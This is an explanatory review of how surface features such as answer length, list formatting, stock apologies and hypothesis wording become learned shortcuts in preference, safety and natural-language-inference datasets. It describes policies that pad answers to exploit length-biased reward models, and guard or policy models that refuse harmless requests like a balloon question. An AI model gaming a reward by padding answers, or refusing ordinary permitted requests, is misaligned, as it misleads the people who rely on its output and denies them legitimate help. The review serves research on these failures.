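# Surface format regularities in preference and safety datasets as learned shortcuts

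## How preference and safety data train a model, and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further on much smaller datasets so that it answers questions helpfully and declines requests that could cause harm. In many of these datasets, the better of two answers tends to be longer or to contain a bulleted list, and a safe reply to a dangerous request tends to open with an apology. A model can fit such data well by learning these patterns, without learning much about helpfulness or harm.

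*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In preference and safety data, a *dataset artifact* is a regularity that predicts the label but isn't part of what the label is meant to represent. A *shortcut* here is a rule that a trained model actually uses, and that works on the training data but differs from the intended behaviour. The relevant artifacts are *surface features*, meaning properties of a text's form, such as its length, list markup or first words, that a program can measure without judging the content.

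### The training data

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a developer samples both responses from the model itself and human labellers mark the one they prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses human judgments but also upvotes on Stack Exchange and synthetic pairs, for which a model wrote the worse answer after being told to be unhelpful.

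A preference pair records which response won but not why. An annotator who picked an answer for its accuracy and one who picked it because it looked thorough leave the same record. The main alternative to pairwise comparison is a rubric, a list of written criteria against which a rater scores each response. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, note that pairwise preferences may capture tacit expertise that a rubric misses, but that they are harder to break down into criteria or audit once aggregated.

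Safety examples pair a harmful prompt with a written refusal, and training raises the probability that the model imitates that refusal, word by word, when given the prompt. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides such a response into a refusal statement and a rationale. The refusal statement is a stock sentence like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". The rationale gives the reason for refusing, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal and can bring severe penalties. Unlike the rationale, the refusal statement hardly varies with the prompt, so the same few words follow every harmful request in the dataset.

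Kim and Kim describe a prompt as having two signals, its intent and its surface wording. Both go with refusal in the training data, so a model can reduce its training loss by relying on either. Which one it relies on affects its response only later, when it gets a prompt on which the signals disagree. For example, "How do I blow up a balloon?" is worded like "How do I blow up a house?" but has a different intent. A model that declines to answer the balloon question has made a false refusal, which means it has refused a harmless request.

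The third sort of data trains guard models, which are separate classifiers that filter what passes between a user and a language model by labeling prompts or responses as harmful or unharmful. Each training example is a prompt and a response with a label. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a dataset of 92,000 such examples. It mixes plain requests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and includes both refusals and compliant answers. The accompanying guard model is trained to detect malicious prompts, risky responses and refusals.

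According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), developers often take unharmful responses from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse, and harmful responses to the same sort of prompt from a model without safety training. This is an easy way to get many examples of each label, but it also makes the label correlate with any verbal habits that distinguish the two models.

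### From preferences to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score for how good the response is. The annotators never gave any numbers, only comparisons, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

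P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

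loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The developer minimizes the average loss over the dataset.

This loss has no term for accuracy or usefulness. Anything that helps predict the chosen response lowers the loss, including surface features. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) make this point in *Patterning in Practice* about a reward model with a known bias toward length and formatting, cues that "genuinely predict which response is chosen" in its training distribution. They attribute the defect to both the training distribution and the learning process, because the data contained the cue and training found a solution that exploits it.

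### From scores to a policy

Developers use the reward model to improve the policy, the language model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

Left alone, this process would push the policy into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy π then maximizes

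average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β leaves the policy free to chase the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y, Rafailov and colleagues give it as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy takes each response's old probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

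Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses in a pair. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of two scores, the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

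loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

With DPO, the developer can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without scoring new samples during training. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, call the reward model implicit in DPO and explicit in ordinary RLHF. An artifact in the preference pairs can therefore reach the policy through either method.

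### How 60% becomes 98%

To illustrate the effect of the exponential, suppose that annotators chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and that the reward model can only use whether a response is long or short. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The reward model is accurate so far, because it predicts that people will choose the longer response 60% of the time, and they do.

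If a policy that writes long and short answers equally often is optimized against this reward with β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer rise from 1 to exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, a probability of 98%. The table repeats the calculation for other imbalances and other values of β.

| Longer response chosen | Score gap | Long answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
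| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 1.386 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the proportions in the data, but Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that, for two outcomes, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO weights a response by its reference probability times p to the power 1/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer it. Typical settings therefore raise p to a power between 10 and 100. Slocum and colleagues add that even if raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms in a sentence, the optimal policy will settle on one of them almost every time.

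With no penalty, a policy that purely maximizes reward always gives the answer most labellers prefer, however small the majority. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a question on which 51% of labellers prefer one answer, and such a policy gives that answer every time. They stress that a better reward model would not help, because the distortion arises even when the scores represent human preferences perfectly. Stopping the training early reduces the distortion but does not change the objective.

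The reward model in the example responds to only one feature, but real reward models respond to many at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any behaviour that can be scored in a response. The behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(r / β) among responses from the starting policy. When the optimization is weak, this condition holds if responses with the behaviour score higher on average than responses without it. In that case, training makes answers longer if long answers score better on average, for whatever reason, even when the reward model also responds to other features.

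The toy example is a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs only approximate. The result also depends on how often the policy writes long answers before training. A policy that starts at 1% would end at 37% with the same reward and β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues also analyse best-of-N sampling, in which a developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, six draws include at least one long answer 98.4% of the time, and best-of-N then keeps a long one. The size of the score gap doesn't matter because best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a gap of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.405.

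### Correlation, use and error

Whether 98% long answers is a bad outcome depends on whether the long answers are better. Discussions of length bias often conflate three claims: that a feature correlates with the label in the data, that a trained model uses the feature, and that using it is a mistake.

Counting is enough to measure correlation in the data. Singhal and colleagues found that annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 56% to 63% of pairs in their three datasets.

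Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Comparing a reward model's average scores on long and short responses does not isolate the effect of length, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with sentiment. Suppose that the very negative texts in a test set also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will still give the negative texts lower scores on average, so it will appear to reward a positive tone. *RATE* defines the effect of an attribute as the average change in reward when that attribute changes and everything else in the response stays the same. Measuring this effect requires counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in only one feature. Such pairs are hard to make because a rewrite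 that changes a text's tone will often correct its typos as well.

Whether using a feature is an error depends on what the label should express, which makes length a difficult case. Singhal and colleagues largely criticize how far RLHF depends on length, but they grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize because a longer answer may be more informative. A reward model that gave no weight to anything correlated with length would have to ignore completeness.

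*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a workable standard: length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is fixed, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Long and short answers can still receive different scores overall. The paper tests this on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be cut to a minimum or extended by several sentences and remain correct. Some recent reward models fail in the opposite direction on this test and penalize verbosity. The standard is good when somebody can check correctness, but it is much less helpful for a request for advice or a short story.

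Length may well cause human preference, so it may not fit Verhoeven and colleagues' description of shortcut features as ones that correlate with preference but do not cause it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that output length systematically confounds people's own judgments. Agreement among raters does not rule this out, since Yang and colleagues observe that raters can converge on surface cues only loosely connected with quality. If annotators simply like long answers, a reward model that favours long answers predicts their preferences correctly but may misjudge the quality of the answers. Padding is still an artifact in that case, because the definition given above refers to what the label should express.

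Refusal wording is an easier case. Feng and colleagues point out that refusal language does not determine whether a response is harmful, because a response can open by declining and then supply the dangerous instructions. If a guard model labels instructions harmful but labels the same instructions unharmful when they follow an apology, it has made a mistake however the label is interpreted.

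## Language-inference datasets that could be solved from half the input

Much of what is known about dataset artifacts comes from natural language inference (NLI), an older task with a simpler label than helpfulness or harm. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

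In the two largest datasets, a simple classifier could label more than half of the test items correctly from the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis alone should carry little information about the label, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to another sentence, the premise.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of these datasets, the Stanford corpus SNLI, which was built from photo captions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The dog sentences above are the examples from the instructions. The corpus has about 570,000 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams,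 Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which used the same method on premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, with prompts adapted to each. In both datasets, workers knew the label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it.

### Classifiers without the premise

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis and learns nothing from it can do no better than the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of about 35%.

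Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural sentence encoder on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table gives the encoder's accuracy on each test set, except for MultiNLI, where the figures are for one of the two development sets.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
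| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
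| SPR | A program converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | A program converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | A program converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six datasets. The largest relative gains came where workers had written sentences to order, but it also beat the baseline on SPR and FN+, which weren't made that way. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", and a classifier can often get these right by learning that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of world knowledge from statistical quirks of the data.

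FN+ contains many non-entailed hypotheses made by replacing a word in the premise with one that was not a paraphrase, which sometimes gave nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues sampled hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. The classifier could apparently use bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

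### The cues and where they came from

To find the cues in SNLI and MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, a calculation that automated audits can extend to other features:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The value is zero when a word is equally common under every label. The counts were smoothed heavily so that rare words wouldn't dominate the ranking.

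Contradictions contained negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and in SNLI also "sleeping" and "cat". Neutral hypotheses had modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "favorite") and clauses of cause or purpose. Entailments had generic words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", or vague quantities like "some" and "at least". None of the top five words for contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's accuracy came from many such cues together.

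Hypothesis length was another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have made some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

Several of these habits match the examples in the instructions. The example entailment replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and adds "outdoors". The example neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". For contradiction, the instructions explain that dogs can't be both running and sitting. A worker who applies this to other photos needs an activity that rules out most others, and sleeping is a convenient choice. Gururangan and colleagues think the examples probably primed the workers, but they didn't test this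 by running the task with different examples.

Most of the individual pairs are fine. In one example on Stanford NLP's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". All five workers who judged the pair correctly called it a contradiction. The artifact exists only in the distribution of examples, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will not find it.

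### The same instructions, given to language models

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write training data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and tested each one on the three generated datasets and the original SNLI. Random guessing would score about 33%.

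| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | On Llama-2's data | On Mistral's data | On GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2's data | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral's data | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4's data | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The model-written datasets were easier to solve without the premise than the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. In a manual check, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so labeling errors don't explain the result.

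The cues also carried over between datasets, with classifiers trained on one model's sentences scoring between 68% and 81% on another's. The classifier trained on human sentences did better on GPT-4's data than on its own test set. The models had not copied SNLI word for word, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label. But all three models had the same prompt, which contains some of the cue words, including "couch" and "outdoors", so the experiment can't separate the prompt's effect from habits the models share.

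Testing a model on a second dataset is a weaker check when the two datasets share artifacts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on either SNLI or MultiNLI had some predictive power on the other. On JOCI, whose hypotheses came from automatic systems, the SNLI cues were nearly useless and the MultiNLI cues were slightly misleading. A model that relies on these cues could therefore do well on another crowd-written dataset but badly on JOCI.

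### Whether a model with both sentences uses the cues

All the classifiers so far received only the hypothesis. A model that receives both the premise and the hypothesis can use the two together or still rely on the hypothesis alone.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They then trained three strong NLI models on complete pairs. The best one scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that published scores had overstated progress.

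The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right probably uses the premise for many of them. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as the finer reasoning needed to recognize a contradiction without a negation.

Later models narrowed the gap. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) built a stricter hard set from SNLI, in which every strongly predictive phrase in the hypothesis points to a wrong label. InferSent, an older model, scored 58.9% on this set and 97.2% on items where the phrases point to the right label. RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, scored 75.8% and 98.9%, respectively.

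A more direct test changes the premise and leaves the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise placed the girl in a green field, and the new one placed her on an ox in the Sahara.

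A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and score close to zero. RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% on the change from neutral to entailment, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Still, the model plainly used the premise most of the time.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a test of whether models use the premise. They replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model changed an original answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on RTE, a smaller dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often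 kept their answer without a relevant premise.

The hypothesis-only score predicted these differences poorly. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models with partial input did far better than the majority baseline, yet models with the full input changed their answers over 97% of the time when the half that the partial-input models never saw was changed. On datasets where partial input helped little, full-input models also mostly did well on this swap test.

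A high score from partial input therefore shows that half of the input predicts the label, but not that a model trained on the whole input uses the shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies labels for what went wrong in an AI agent's run, still makes this distinction. It tests whether a model uses a cue by moving the cue while leaving the agent's error in place.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

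A low score from partial input doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the items it had previously failed. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". A person would not see a contradiction between the two, but children near cameras are usually smiling in the training captions.

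The best-known shortcut of this sort is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this rule gives the right label if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it.

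Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs made from templates, half of them entailments. It covers the overlap rule and two special cases. In the first, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is paired with "The actor danced". In the second, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is paired with "The artist slept".

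BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailments right for each of the three rules, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on examples that only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, but their errors fell about equally on both labels, so they were probably not following the same rules.

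McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, and its MultiNLI score didn't fall. BERT could evidently learn the distinction given enough counterexamples. But when the added data included passive sentences only as non-entailments, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, possibly because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

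### What recurs in preference and safety data

Safety training repeats the conditions that produced SNLI's cues. A developer who needs a safe reply to a harmful prompt starts with the label and then obtains a text to fit it. A stock apology is an easy way to do this, just as using "sleeping" was an easy way to write a contradiction. The label can also depend on how the text was produced, as it did in FN+. This weakness affects guard-model data drawn from two different models and preference pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer.

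In ordinary preference pairs, the annotator chooses between two finished answers and writes neither. This makes them more like the datasets in which people labelled ready-made pairs, where the hypothesis-only gains were small or absent. If longer answers win, the cause must be what annotators like or how the answers already differed. Length is also more clearly an artifact in NLI, because making a sentence longer doesn't make it more neutral.

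The consequences also differ because an NLI model only labels sentences that somebody else wrote. A shortcut makes the model less accurate on items where the cue misleads, but no policy amplifies the cue.

The hypothesis-only test needs some adjustment for preference and safety datasets. Its nearest equivalent hides the prompt and predicts the label from the response, but much of a response's quality can legitimately be judged without the prompt. A garbled answer is bad whatever the question, and working instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt. A high score from the response alone is therefore weak evidence of an artifact, while a high score from only its length or first few words is stronger evidence because these contain so little of the content.

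## Longer answers in three preference datasets

Several groups had noticed that RLHF makes a model's answers longer, but they mostly attributed this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced it to the reward model and the preference data. They used the three helpfulness datasets from the first section. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack Exchange has technical questions, with preferences taken from upvotes. RLCD, a set of conversations, has synthetic pairs of replies, one of which is deliberately unhelpful. Only RLCD resembles SNLI, in that its text was produced to fit a label chosen beforehand.

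For each dataset, they trained a reward model based on Llama-7B, an open language model from 2023, and used it to train a policy of the same size. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
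| Longer answer chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Each correlation between length and reward is an average of the correlations within sets of eight generated answers to the same prompt. A value of 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with length. Because the answers in each set share a prompt, the correlations can't result from some questions attracting both long answers and high scores.

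The size of the imbalance doesn't predict the correlation. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance and the highest correlation. Its reward model is also the least accurate, beating a rule that always picks the longer answer by only six points, compared with 17 points on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues attribute this to how little else the reward model learns from the data. Over several passes through the data, they recorded the gap between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both in pairs it ranked correctly and in pairs it ranked incorrectly. The model may therefore learn to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs and learn very little from the rest.

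### How much of the reward gain came from length

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets. Some of the gain could come from better answers and some from longer ones, so Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

non-length gain = Σ w(b) × [mean reward after PPO − mean reward before PPO, in bucket b].

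Here w(b) is the share of all outputs, from before and after training combined, that fall in bucket b. Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%. The average reward rises by 0.8, but the reward within each bucket is unchanged, so the non-length gain is zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
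|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the best-known number in the paper, but it is less reliable than it looks. PPO more than doubled the length of WebGPT answers, so the comparison rests on the few buckets that held outputs from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty (β = 0.12), which kept the lengths closer together. The resulting 15% is probably the safer estimate, and it still means that most of the gain came from length. The share on Stack Exchange may be higher partly because output length was capped and answers there started close to the cap, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

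Whatever the penalty, the method also counts some improvements in quality as effects of length. If the policy adds a useful paragraph to a short answer, the answer moves to a bucket for longer answers and the whole improvement counts as length. The non-length gain therefore measures improvement at a fixed length, which may be less than the total improvement in quality.

### Length as the only reward

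In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and rewarded the policy for length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

The formula peaks at a target length L and falls off on either side. L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD, all above the starting average lengths. The formula does not depend on the question or the content of the answer.

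AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, judged each policy's answers against the starting policy's on 500 prompts. A policy no better than the starting one would win 50% of the time. The table gives win rates, with the mean answer length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
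| PPO with length as the reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. A win rate of 58% on WebGPT is therefore poor evidence that the reward model learned what a good answer is, since a formula that ignores the question gets 56%.

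Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting policy and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers added 41 tokens and won 48%. RLCD shows the same pattern. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. The easiest way to write more is to repeat text, but repetitive text is improbable under the starting policy and so incurs a large penalty. A policy that has to be both longer and plausible may add description instead. If so, training for length improved the answers somewhat, even though the reward did not measure quality.

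### Balancing the data

Changes to the reinforcement-learning stage did not remove the effect. Singhal and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, dropped long outputs from training and subtracted a penalty for length. Every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting policy, and several runs that penalized length or dropped long outputs failed to train. Length penalties can work in newer set-ups, although *Reward Bias Substitution* found that one such penalty made the policy overconfident as its answers got shorter.

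The remaining option was to change the data. To balance a dataset, they grouped its pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. They also tried adding pairs in which a rejected answer to the question asked is preferred to a chosen answer to a different question. The preferred answer in these pairs is the more relevant one, and the preference isn't directly related to length. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

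| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With added mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing makes the training set smaller, which may account for part of the loss, but the result fits the earlier finding that this reward model had learned little besides length.

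The results on Stack Exchange were much better. The reward model kept an accuracy of 62% with almost no correlation with length, and the policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. A reward model can evidently learn something other than length from this dataset once length is no longer useful.

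RLCD is puzzling because balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove than a simple imbalance would be. Another possibility is that the reward model uses other features that correlate with length and predict the label, since balancing only breaks the link between length and the label itself. The worse replies in RLCD came from a model instructed to be unhelpful. A reward model that learned to recognize unhelpful replies would give low scores to brief, evasive ones, so its scores would correlate with length even if it never used length. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

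The mismatched pairs did best overall. They roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it on the other two datasets, without lowering accuracy. Results for the policies were less consistent. The judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 58% of the time on Stack Exchange, but only 44% of the time on RLCD.

### Whether a preference for length is legitimate

Singhal and colleagues give one example where a longer answer is better and one where it isn't. The first is a WebGPT question that asks which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting policy gave a short, wrong answer: paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why at length. The second question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting policy answered in one sentence that muscle memory prevents it. The trained policy discussed safety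 concerns and medical conditions, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

Whether a reward model favors longer answers also depends on what annotators are judging. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. In such comparisons, a short refusal is often the harmless reply.

Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three levels of quality, set by the prompt, and asked practising attorneys to compare them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. They then kept the "excellent" documents and regenerated the weaker ones to be longer, so that a document that had been 300 words shorter than the excellent one was now about 300 words longer. Twelve attorneys judged 300 of the altered pairs, having already seen the original version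 of each. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Under a simple model in which the swap reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, and everything else accounts for 7.0. This estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for the part that doesn't depend on length is 6% to 57% of the original advantage. Yang and colleagues also stress that the model can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance, because the extra words may contain useful analysis.

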